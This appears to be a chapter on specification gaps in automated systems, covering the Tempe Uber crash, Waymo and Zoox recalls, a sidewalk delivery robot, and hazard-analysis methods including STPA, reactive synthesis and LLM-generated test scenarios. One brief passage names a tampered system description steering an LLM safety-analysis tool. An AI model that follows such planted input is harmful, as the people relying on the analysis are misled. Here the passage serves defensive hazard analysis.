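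Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a very common type of neural network can approach 100 percent confidence on inputs far from its training data, so high confidence is not a reliable sign of a good fit either.

Many designers add a category called "other". Someone then has to collect training examples for it and decide what the rest of the system should do with an unidentified object. A similar problem arose at Thule, where a computer with no learned parts had to interpret echoes from the moon.

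### Models that pass the same tests

A trained component can also leave out a relevant feature even though no one chose to omit it. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Engineers generally accept a model because it does well on test data from the same source as the training data, but many different models may pass that test, and they can behave differently on data from other sources.

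One of the paper's illustrations is an epidemic. In the first weeks, the number of infected people grows roughly as

I(t) = I₀ e^((β − γ)t)

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and γ is the rate at which people recover. Early case counts reveal only the difference between the two. If β is 0.3 per day and γ is 0.1, the growth rate is 0.2. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, the growth rate is also 0.2, and both models fit the early data equally well. Under the standard equations, however, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 9 percent in the second.

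D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in large neural networks. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Image classifiers with almost identical scores on the usual test differed much more on blurred or pixelated pictures. Models trained to detect diabetic eye disease had similar accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

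The factoring program that answered 1 and 14 is a similar case, because both it and the program its author wanted met the specification. With a trained model, the random seed may determine which of the programs that meet the specification is produced, and the engineers may not know that others were possible.

Later research has been more encouraging in some areas. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared many models and found that those with higher scores on familiar data usually scored higher on shifted data too, often in a nearly straight-line relationship. Where this holds, ordinary test scores are a good guide to which model to choose, but the team also found exceptions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Damien Teney and colleagues showed that models with higher scores on familiar data can even do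 worse on shifted data. One of their datasets consisted of tissue slides from several hospitals, where a model can do well on familiar slides by relying on features that don't carry over to a new hospital.

These results concern models' average accuracy after a particular change. They provide little evidence about how a model will handle a single rare object in the road, because it can fail on that object every time while its average accuracy stays high. An engineer could reveal the difference between two models with the right test input, but would first have to think of that input, as with the flooded road.

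### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed what the system had registered.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The system first classified her as a vehicle. When the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected her, the system changed the classification to "other". It then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before briefly classifying her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Herzberg was crossing away from any crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians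 crossing outside crosswalks.

The category mattered because the system used it to predict where each object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane, and that an "other" would stay where it was. Whenever the category changed, the system also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore didn't combine all the sensors' measurements of Herzberg's position, which together would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane. Like Jackson's lift with the worn brake, the system received evidence of the problem but had no instruction to use it.

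About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the system detected that a collision was coming. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, because the developers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was meant to step in if the danger was real. After that second, if hard braking within set limits could no longer prevent the crash, the system would only sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. It did so 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to turn off whenever the automated system was driving.

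The distances show the effect of these choices. A car travelling at 44 miles per hour covers about 20 metres a second and needs roughly 28 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. Radar first detected Herzberg about 110 metres away. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 24 metres remained. The car could no longer stop, but hard braking from then on could in principle have cut its speed at impact to less than 20 miles per hour, instead of the 39 at which it hit her.

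The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. These findings are consistent with the account of the software. Uber had left out a kind of pedestrian who appears on most city streets, and it relied on a bored operator to compensate for whatever the software lacked.

The Tempe crash shows two of the patterns. For more than four seconds, the system put Herzberg in categories that didn't fit. Then it recognised the hazard but did almost nothing for one second. Better classification would probably have prevented the crash, but the system would still have delayed its response the next time it recognised an obstacle late.

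### Flooded roads

A clearer case of a system recognizing something but not responding adequately came eight years later. In the United States, companies must report vehicle safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The reports are the companies' own accounts, but they sometimes include what an automated car had detected.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove in. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reported that floodwater carried off an empty Waymo in San Antonio at about that time.

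In the earlier example of the delivery car, the difficulty was noticing the flood at all. This car had noticed water but may not have known how deep it was, in which case the right response depends on the chance, p, that the water is deep. Suppose again that driving into deep water means a loss of 500 and a detour means a loss of 1. Driving on has an average loss of 500p, so the car should take the detour whenever p is greater than 1 in 500. If the only alternative is to stop in a fast lane, where another driver may run into the back of the car, the loss from stopping might be 20, and the car should stop only if p is greater than 1 in 25.

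Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its software used a calculation like this, but one could explain why designers might accept a milder response on faster roads, where the defect appeared. Slowing down is sensible for a large puddle but does little if the water is deep enough to float the car.

A car can also be too cautious. In early May, according to FOX 7 Austin, a Waymo blocked traffic in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. A rule that stops for all water would have saved the first car but caused more blockages like this one. To handle both situations, a car needs a way to judge depth or a person to ask.

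Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to restrict where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes, so that they would be less likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. This didn't change how the cars responded to water, and it relied on a new assumption, that Waymo can identify beforehand where and when dangerous floods will occur.

The assumption soon failed in Atlanta. Waymo said a storm there in May flooded roads before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The company said such alerts were only one of the inputs it used. A passenger said her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. An agent had to reverse it out, and about 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded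 road at normal speed. AJC also asked how a Waymo would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main, but the company didn't answer.

In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said a pause was the responsible choice in the short term. In the long term, he said, a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because everyone else does. Restricting the operating domain gives engineers time to write a proper response to flooding. They still have to write it because a burst pipe can flood a road on a sunny day.

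### Closed lanes

In Waymo's next recall, the cars sometimes seem to have had an appropriate response but given another goal priority over it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 incidents in which Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones.

Six of these happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs, drove past them, and entered construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when the cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. In the same filing, Waymo said the system had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

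Suppose a car recognises a closed lane and would normally stay out of it, but a truck drifts towards the car from the other side. Many human drivers would swerve between the cones if the closed lane was empty and the alternative was a crash. They would probably not do so to gain a little extra space, and they would leave the closed lane as soon as they could. A system that always ranks "avoid other traffic" above "stay out of construction zones" can't distinguish between avoiding a crash and gaining a little space. Its designers may have ranked the two goals with ordinary traffic in mind, where the order seems obviously right.

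Waymo's remedy dealt with both possibilities. New software improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight against other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it might be in one, which matters because the car can then respond usefully while it is still unsure. All the driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

A ranking of goals also appears in the background of Waymo's school-bus recall. Cars that had stopped for a bus moved off too early, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles.

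After the June update, Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and another three on 9 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. In one case, police cars were driving abreast to hold back traffic and clear the road ahead. A Waymo tried to overtake them and ended up briefly on the hard shoulder, until the police closed that as well. A system with no concept of a moving roadblock could treat the police cars as slow vehicles with a free lane beside them. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, but it issued another recall and took its cars off US freeways while it worked on a remedy.

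The earlier update may well have fixed what it was meant to fix. A lane can be closed with cones, signs, barriers, workers with flags or a row of police cars. A human driver sees at once that all of these mean the lane is closed, but an automated system may have to learn them one at a time.

### Specification gap or performance limitation

We can distinguish a specification gap from a performance limitation by imagining the same system with perfect perception of everything in its categories. If it would still have caused harm, its specification or environment model left something out. Otherwise, the actual system did poorly at something its specification already covered. The test gives the following results for these cases, some of them tentative.

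| Case | Pattern | Gap or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, 1993 | Permission condition not met in time | Model gap |
| Copenhagen, 2022 | Permission condition lost during an action | Model gap |
| Tempe, 2018, before the hazard was recognised | Forced into a known category | Model gap, made worse by unstable classification |
| Tempe, 2018, the last 1.2 seconds | Hazard recognised without an adequate response | Specification gap that Uber accepted to avoid false alarms |
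| Waymo on a flooded road, April 2026 | Hazard recognised without an adequate response | Probably a specification gap |
| Waymo in Phoenix, April 2026 | Closure not recognised | Possibly a performance limitation |
| Waymo in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Right response outranked, closure not recognised, or both | Unclear |

Warsaw is the easiest case to classify, because the struts and wheel sensors reported their own state correctly and the computer still produced the wrong result. Even so, the crew bears some of the responsibility, because it landed with a tailwind above the limit, outside the aircraft's operating domain. But nobody reading that limit would have learned that a fast landing on one wheel could keep the spoilers shut.

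The flood recall could change category with more information. If the car correctly estimated that the water might be too deep and the software made it proceed slowly, the response was at fault. If the car badly underestimated the chance of deep water, perception was partly at fault. The taxi in Atlanta that drove in at normal speed may not have detected the water at all, which would make that incident a performance limitation even though it looks like the one in Texas. The filings rarely settle such questions, and the field for the cause is blank in both the flood and construction-zone reports.

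Smoke is even harder to handle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 robotaxis belonging to Zoox, another US company. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car came to a fire hidden by heavy smoke, where firefighters had not yet put out any cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it out, and the firefighters then blocked two of the three lanes with cones.

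Zoox wrote in its filing that the software update "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke. If the capability already existed, the specification covered smoke and the car performed badly, which points to a performance limitation. But Zoox also wrote that the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations, "particularly in active emergency scenes". Perhaps the designers had treated smoke only as something that reduces visibility, like fog, and not as a sign that firefighters and hoses might be in the road. In that case the model did have a gap, and a better smoke detector would fix only part of the problem.

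Waymo's other November recall is closer to a pure specification gap. On 8 May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid, a police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and the car stopped at the line. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision after the officer was temporarily out of view. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. The car had detected, interpreted and followed the signal, but it apparently had no rule that an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, and better cameras would not have supplied one.

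## How designers look for gaps before deployment

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when she found a delivery robot standing on the kerb ramp at the far side. In an essay on the National Center on Disability and Journalism's website, she recalled that the robot did not move as the walk signal was ending. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road, and she had to squeeze past the robot to reach the pavement. The Pitt News reported that the university had paused its trial of the Starship Technologies robots (*Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*, 2019). Another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, told the Pittsburgh news site TribLive that she got stuck behind one on a ramp for three cycles of the lights.

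Hollander (2025), in *Spec bugs*, guessed that nobody had thought a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. The guess is plausible, since the robot on Forbes Avenue hadn't hit anybody and standing still is usually the safest thing a robot can do. But Hollander founded Foretellix, which sells testing software for automated vehicles, so he has an interest in stressing such oversights. Designers have several ways of looking for omissions before a system goes into service. The robot is a useful example for illustrating them, although knowing the omission in advance makes each method look more effective than it would in practice.

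### Turning each goal into its opposite

Designers tend to write goals and assumptions for a world in which things go well. In obstacle analysis, they take each one in turn, suppose that it is false, and ask what could have made it false. The requirements researchers van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, gave this a formal basis. An obstacle O to a goal G has to meet two conditions:

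O, A ⊢ ¬G

A ⊬ ¬O

The symbol ¬ means "not", and ⊬ means "does not follow". In words, if O occurs, then G fails, and the environment assumptions don't rule O out.

Suppose the delivery robot's designers wrote down the goal that everyone who starts to cross on a walk signal can get off the road before the traffic moves. The goal fails if somebody is still in the road when the traffic moves, perhaps because they are slow, have fallen, or are blocked by something. If A includes the facts that a wheelchair user can leave the road only by the ramp and that a robot on the ramp blocks it, then "the robot waits on the ramp" meets both conditions. The designers would then judge how likely and how serious this obstacle is and choose a remedy, such as having the robot wait beside the ramp.

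They can treat assumptions in the same way. "Pedestrians will walk round a stationary robot" sounds harmless until somebody asks who couldn't.

Sometimes designers can even prove that they have found every obstacle. A set O₁ to Oₙ is complete if

¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, A ⊢ G

so that the goal is certain to hold when none of the obstacles occurs. But this is completeness relative to A, and a designer who leaves kerb ramps out of A can prove it without ever finding the one that matters.

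Obstacle analysis also depends on having the right goals to negate. If the robot's designers had written only "never hit anyone" and "deliver on time", negating those goals would have identified collisions and late deliveries, but not a robot blocking a ramp. The method works well on stated assumptions and on goals that people remembered to include, so it can miss a requirement gap of this sort.

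### Asking when a command would be unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. Her method for finding such requirements is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Older methods mostly look for failures. In fault tree analysis, engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences. According to Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, STPA also covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, even when no component has failed, as with the spoilers at Warsaw.

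*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the analysis into four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows where commands come from, where they go, and what information comes back. Next, they use a fixed list of ways a command can go wrong to identify when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

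For the delivery robot, one loss is injury to a person, and one hazard is that the robot is in the way of somebody who needs to leave the road. The control structure might consist of a remote operator, the robot's software and its motors. The table applies the fixed list to a single command, "drive".

| What happens to the command | When it would be unsafe |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't send it | The robot is on a kerb ramp and a wheelchair user needs the ramp |
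| The software sends it | A wheelchair user is coming up the ramp towards the robot |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The walk signal is about to end, so the robot will still be in the road when traffic moves |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The robot halts with half its body across the ramp |

The top row describes what happened on Forbes Avenue. A designer worried about collisions will think mostly about when the robot must not move, and the list makes the designer also consider when it must move.

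The final step then turns up three possibilities. The robot may wait on the ramp for the next walk signal. It may have lost contact with its operator. Or it may detect the wheelchair and keep blocking the ramp because its rule for preventing collisions requires it to stop whenever a person is close. Each possibility needs a different remedy, and a designer who had considered only where the robot waits would miss the third.

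But the list supplies only half of each sentence. The analyst still has to complete "not moving is unsafe when…", and someone who has never depended on a kerb ramp may write "when a car is coming" and go on to the next row. STPA is better than obstacle analysis at prompting analysts to think about inaction, but they still need to know who else uses the pavement.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the prompts help. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016), 21 students applied STPA and the two older methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. With STPA they covered a larger number of different software safety requirements, but inexperienced analysts needed more time. The result fits the theory, since the older methods concentrate on failures. However, the experiment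 was small and its participants were students, and a higher count of requirements doesn't show how many important ones everybody missed.

Analysts have since tried to make the last step depend less on individual imagination. Thomas (2025) reported in *Developing STPA Scenarios* that a more formal procedure for this step was more repeatable and often caught flaws nobody had known about, though it added steps and rules and took longer to teach.

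Language models can now draft this kind of analysis, and *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that does so. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed while validation errors were still unresolved, and a tampered system description that steered the whole analysis. These come from the software around the model, so switching to a better model would not remove them.

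### Letting a program find the missing assumption

In Jackson's scheme, A, S ⊢ R, designers write all three parts and check that R follows. In reactive synthesis, they write only A and R, in a logic that can express conditions such as "always" and "again and again", and a program searches for an S that makes R follow. The program treats the environment as an opponent that can do anything A allows. If that opponent can make every possible controller violate R, the specification (A and R together) is "unrealizable", and the program can produce a counter-strategy that shows how the environment does this.

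Take a warehouse robot that has to visit a shelf and a packing table again and again without ever driving into a wall. Let w(c, t) be true if there is a wall in square c of the floor at time t. Any person would consider the task possible, but the program reports that it is not. In the counter-strategy, the walls slide in front of the robot. Nobody had told the program that walls stay where they are, so the designer adds

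w(c, t + 1) = w(c, t) for every square c and time t

and the program then finds a controller, as long as there is an open route.

The program's lack of common sense is useful here because the fact about walls has to be written down, whereas a human colleague would have assumed it without mentioning it. People can then ask whether it is true of everything the robot might hit. In a similar case in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024), a user states that an obstacle is static, and the obstacle then moves into an aisle just as the robot heads there. The proof no longer applies, but the designers know which assumption failed.

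When a specification is unrealizable, designers may also be tempted to add any assumption that makes synthesis succeed. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a toy forklift whose controller could fail on a real floor even though synthesis had succeeded. The developers assumed that turning would clear the forklift's distance sensor, but a forklift that turns 90 degrees in a corner faces another wall. They considered a weaker assumption, that turning would eventually lead to a clear view, but found it was still too strong. They also saw the forklift turn once and then stop and wait for the obstacle to disappear.

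The program can reveal a missing assumption only about something the designer has allowed to vary. Ma'ayan and Maoz, in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 students through a semester in which they wrote 599 versions of 88 specifications. The median specification for a controller at a road junction contained 17 assumptions. For a simple robot that had to avoid fixed obstacles, the median numbers of assumptions and environment variables were both zero. The students had presumably written the obstacles into the map as constants. If the obstacles are constants, the program cannot report that the design relies on them staying still, and the assumption stays hidden in the map. Likewise, it cannot report that the warehouse floor might be wet if the model has no variable for the floor.

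It can also be hard to write requirements as precisely as synthesis needs. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, give the example of the UK Highway Code's advice to move back to the left after overtaking as soon as you can without cutting in. Learner drivers spend a lot of time finding out what that means in particular cases. Another rule, against pulling out when it would make another driver slow down, can't become a formal requirement until somebody specifies what other drivers might do.

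### Controllers that exploit their assumptions

A synthesised controller must satisfy a statement of the form "if A, then R". In logic, such a statement is true whenever A is false, so a controller can meet its specification by making A false.

Suppose the delivery robot's specification assumes that anyone in front of it will eventually move out of its way, and requires it to keep making deliveries. A controller could leave the robot on the kerb ramp forever. The wheelchair user can't get past, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to make deliveries. Under the usual rules it would still have to meet its safety conditions, such as never hitting anyone, but it can do that by standing still. According to *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019), synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that break their own assumptions. Checks can now detect specifications that allow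 this, and some newer algorithms look for controllers that leave the environment able to satisfy the assumptions.

A specification that looks sound can still produce a useless robot. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of writing specifications, which differ partly in how they treat an action that fails and must be retried. The researchers generated controllers for a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated robot that moves objects around, and a small drone. Only one way of writing the specifications gave working controllers in all six comparisons within the computing budget. Another could give controllers that were logically correct but entered a loop from which the robot could never reach its goal. The researchers therefore added an automatic audit that checks each controller for dead ends and such loops, and prevents faulty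 controllers from being turned into robot software.

This audit could catch a robot that waits on a ramp forever, if someone had specified leaving the ramp as part of the goal. It would not catch a robot that waits for only three cycles of the lights, because that robot eventually reaches its destination.

### Measuring how much change a design tolerates

Rather than ask whether the assumptions are true, designers can ask how wrong they may be before the requirement fails. Kang, in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, notes that engineers already do this for buildings and aircraft, but less often for software. If Δ is a change in the environment and A′ describes the changed environment, a design may satisfy

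S, A ⊢ R

but

S, A′ ⊬ R

The task is to find which changes the design S can withstand, and if necessary to replace it with a design that withstands more.

Jackson's lift gives a simple case. The motor goes off when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and if the car then coasts d inches, it stops d − 8.25 inches above the floor. Suppose passengers can manage a step of up to half an inch in either direction. The design then works as long as

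7.75 ≤ d ≤ 8.75

The expected value, 8 inches, is only a quarter of an inch from the lower limit. A designer who saw this range would probably want a different design, or at least frequent brake checks, well before the brake was worn enough for the car to coast 14 inches.

In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023), Kang and colleagues formally defined tolerance to environmental deviations for systems that move between separate states. Engineers supply a model of the machine, a model of its normal environment and a safety property. A deviation is a set of extra transitions, or moves between states, that the normal environment would not make. A program computes which deviations leave the safety property intact, so engineers can compare two designs that both work in the normal environment and choose the one that tolerates more deviations.

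Trying every deviation separately would be impractical. A simple model of the ramp might record only whether the robot is on it and whether the pedestrian is in the road or on the pavement, and allow two actions. It would have four states and 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 conceivable transitions. A deviation can include or omit each of the 32, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible deviations for one robot and one pedestrian. Kang and colleagues' algorithms avoid listing them all. Many of them would also be physically absurd, and *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) uses constraints from knowledge of the system to filter those out.

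Unlike methods that rely on an analyst's imagination, this approach can identify a dangerous effect before anyone has thought of a cause. In the normal model, a pedestrian who reaches the far side steps up onto the pavement. In one deviation, the pedestrian stays in the road while the robot is on the ramp. The program would find that the design can't tolerate this, though nobody had mentioned wheelchairs. But the model must already include the pedestrian's position, and the safety property must cover being stuck in the road. If the model describes only the robot and the things it might hit, the program can check billions of deviations without finding the problem.

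Where no formal model exists, Kang suggests borrowing guide words from the chemical industry. An engineer takes a statement such as "the network delivers messages in 50 milliseconds on average" and applies MORE to get a slow network, or NOT to get one that delivers nothing. Applying NOT to "pedestrians walk round a stationary robot" gives a statement that closely describes the incident in Pittsburgh. Similar rules can be used to list human errors. If a therapist has to choose radiation settings, enter the patient's details and press a button to confirm, leaving out or repeating each step in turn gives six test cases.

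Designers can't protect a system against everything they find this way. Kang, for example, thinks it's unrealistic to expect an automated car to cope with a driver who is trying to hit it.

### Known and unknown scenarios

Car engineers organise their search for gaps around scenarios, which are short stretches of traffic with particular roads, weather and road users. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 sorts these scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

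| | Engineers know the scenario | Engineers don't know it |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Most of the work is moving scenarios out of area 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) summarises the standard as requiring engineers to look for triggering conditions, reduce the risks they find, test the known scenarios, and then test for unknown ones, for instance by randomising simulations. When a test exposes a new hazard, the scenario moves to area 2. It reaches area 1 only after someone changes the system or its operating domain and shows that the change works. The moonrise at Thule was in area 3 until 5 October 1960, then briefly in area 2, and in area 1 once the Moon Gater worked.

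The analysis can start with a plain description and become more exact later. *What's Really Different with AI* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an automated car drives past a row of parked vehicles on a city street as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in an area hidden from the car. The car can't predict what a pedestrian it can't see will do, and the paper traces this to the specification, which doesn't mention hidden areas that may contain people.

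Nolte and colleagues propose adding hidden areas, such as the space behind a parked van, to the car's model of the world and requiring the car to respond to the people who may be in them. A better camera would not help much, because it can't see through the van. If the car uses machine learning, its training data must also contain labelled examples of hidden areas.

It also leaves a difficult choice about speed. Suppose a pedestrian may come into view x metres ahead, the car takes half a second to react, and it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At a speed of v metres per second it can stop in time if

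0.5v + v²/14 ≤ x

The highest safe speed is about 32 kilometres per hour for x = 10 and about 14 for x = 3. A car that slowed to 14 beside every parked vehicle would frustrate the drivers behind it. The analysis identifies the feature the specification left out, but people still have to decide how much of the resulting risk to accept.

The example is better evidence of how engineers can handle a gap than of how they would find one, because Nolte and colleagues took the scenario from earlier publications, and most human drivers already know that children run out from behind parked cars. To find gaps, engineers try to work systematically through combinations of behaviours and conditions. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, list 21 behaviours, such as changing lanes or turning left across traffic, and cross them with a six-layer description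 of the operating domain that runs from road geometry to digital information. With only four settings for each layer, there would be 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and testing every behaviour in each would take about 86,000 scenarios. Some combinations make no sense, but real layers have far more than four settings.

Hollander recommends tests that lightly mix many kinds of risk rather than exploring one in depth. A Cruise robotaxi, for instance, collided with a fire engine that was on the wrong side of the road and going through a red light. A tester who varied only one thing at a time might never have produced that combination. Hollander also advises testing just outside the operating domain, because a car whose domain excludes snow can still be on the road when snow starts to fall.

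Hollander also suggests turning old failures into general patterns. Soldiers once called an air strike on themselves because a military targeting device had reset its coordinates when somebody changed the battery. Many other systems have batteries, so testers can check what information each one loses when the power goes off. Similarly, the stationary delivery robot might lead them to consider an automated car that stays parked as a tsunami approaches.

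### Scenarios from language models

A language model is trained on text about far more situations than any team of testers has met, so it seems a natural source of unusual scenarios. Hodge and colleagues built a system that runs on a laptop and uses two fairly small models. One generates scenarios from descriptions of the environment, the robot and its requirements, then revises them using feedback from the other. A simulator then tests the robot in each scenario.

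The robot in the experiment moves around a circular room and has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. It learned this by trial and error over 15 million practice scenarios. In the tests, each scenario ran 50 times. If the robot succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, crashed more than 24 times, or reached less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the first model wrote similar scenarios to explore the weakness. Otherwise the model had to write scenarios unlike its recent ones.

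Hodge and colleagues compared this with two random generators, using 512 scenarios and 25,600 runs for each method. The robot succeeded in about 82 percent of runs with one random generator and 80 percent with the other, which used at least five obstacles per scenario. The robot succeeded less often and collided more in the language model's scenarios. The model also wrote a description of each layout, which made the failures easier to group. Two of the three worst scenarios had dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point. In one of these, the robot collided 144 times in 50 runs. In a revised version with fewer obstacles near the start, it collided 89 times but ran out of time in 15 runs instead of 2.

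These are real weaknesses, and someone could now train the robot on them. But the comparison is less impressive than it may sound, partly because some of the model's scenarios were harder only through being more crowded. The model usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit in its instructions. The robot had also practised with smaller obstacles than the tests allowed. The model tended to arrange obstacles in circles, lines and diamonds, and covered the room less evenly than the random generators, one of which found a very bad scenario by luck. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods, which seems right.

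The scenario format is a more basic limit. A scenario lists obstacles and tiles, with their positions, sizes and numbers. If the language model adds a new field, the checking software treats it as an error and can send the scenario back for revision. This check helps keep the simulator running, but it would also reject the model's most valuable suggestions, such as a wet floor or a person who needs to get past. Larger models would probably produce more varied layouts, and Hodge and colleagues plan to add moving obstacles, but a model can reveal a missing kind of thing only if the format has room for it or a person reads the rejected suggestions.

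### Whether simulation can find what the model omits

Hodge and colleagues' formula counts a scenario as known and safe if the robot completes it in simulation without breaking a safety limit. Smith would have objected to the word "safe", because a simulation tests the robot only against a model of the world. If the simulated street has no wheelchair users, the simulation won't show that a robot waiting on a kerb ramp can block them.

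Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, describe the same difficulty from the designer's side. They imagine a customer asking whether a robot that parks cars would notice a child left on the back seat or a pet asleep under a wheel. The makers need good answers to these questions, and must also give people confidence about conditions nobody has stated yet. Harel and colleagues call for more faithful simulation of people and other systems as part of the answer, but a more faithful simulation can still leave out conditions that matter.

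Smith's objection is correct about relying on any one model, but it is weaker against designers who use several. A simulator may include things that the model behind the specification omits, particularly if different people built the two. In the circular room, the robot sometimes pushed an obstacle out of its way when it was boxed in. The designers had meant the robot to avoid obstacles, but the simulator's physics also let it push them, so the simulation exposed behaviour that the requirements did not cover. Similarly, a lift simulator that includes brake wear can reveal a fault in a specification that ignores it.

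This works only when the models differ where the gap is. Two teams of engineers who all walk to work may build quite different simulators that both leave out wheelchair users.

Records from real streets are better for finding omissions because they can include events nobody thought of in advance. If a lift's log shows the car coasting 14 inches when the model predicts 8, something in A is wrong, even if nobody has guessed that the brake is the cause. Nolte and colleagues want this monitoring to continue for as long as a vehicle is in service, and they want it to be possible to ground a whole fleet if a development assumption turns out to be dangerously wrong.

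Logs contain only what sensors register and what engineers choose to save. The log of the robot on Forbes Avenue may well have shown nothing unusual, since the robot had stopped at a kerb and touched nobody. Ackerman's complaint revealed the gap. TribLive asked Starship how many complaints about pavement access it had received and how it evaluated them, but a company representative did not answer. A morning's trial with a few wheelchair users, on a street closed to traffic, might have shown designers the same gap before the robots reached Forbes Avenue.

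## Estimating how many dangerous situations remain unseen

After engineers search for gaps, somebody has to judge how much danger remains beyond the problems they found. Engineers call this residual risk, the risk left after they have dealt with the known hazards, including risk from situations nobody has identified. They can't count those situations directly, but a test record contains some evidence about them. One method uses the number of failures in the record, and another uses the number of kinds of event that appear only once.

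### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent of one another. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p must choose n large enough that a system failing at rate p would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

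Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

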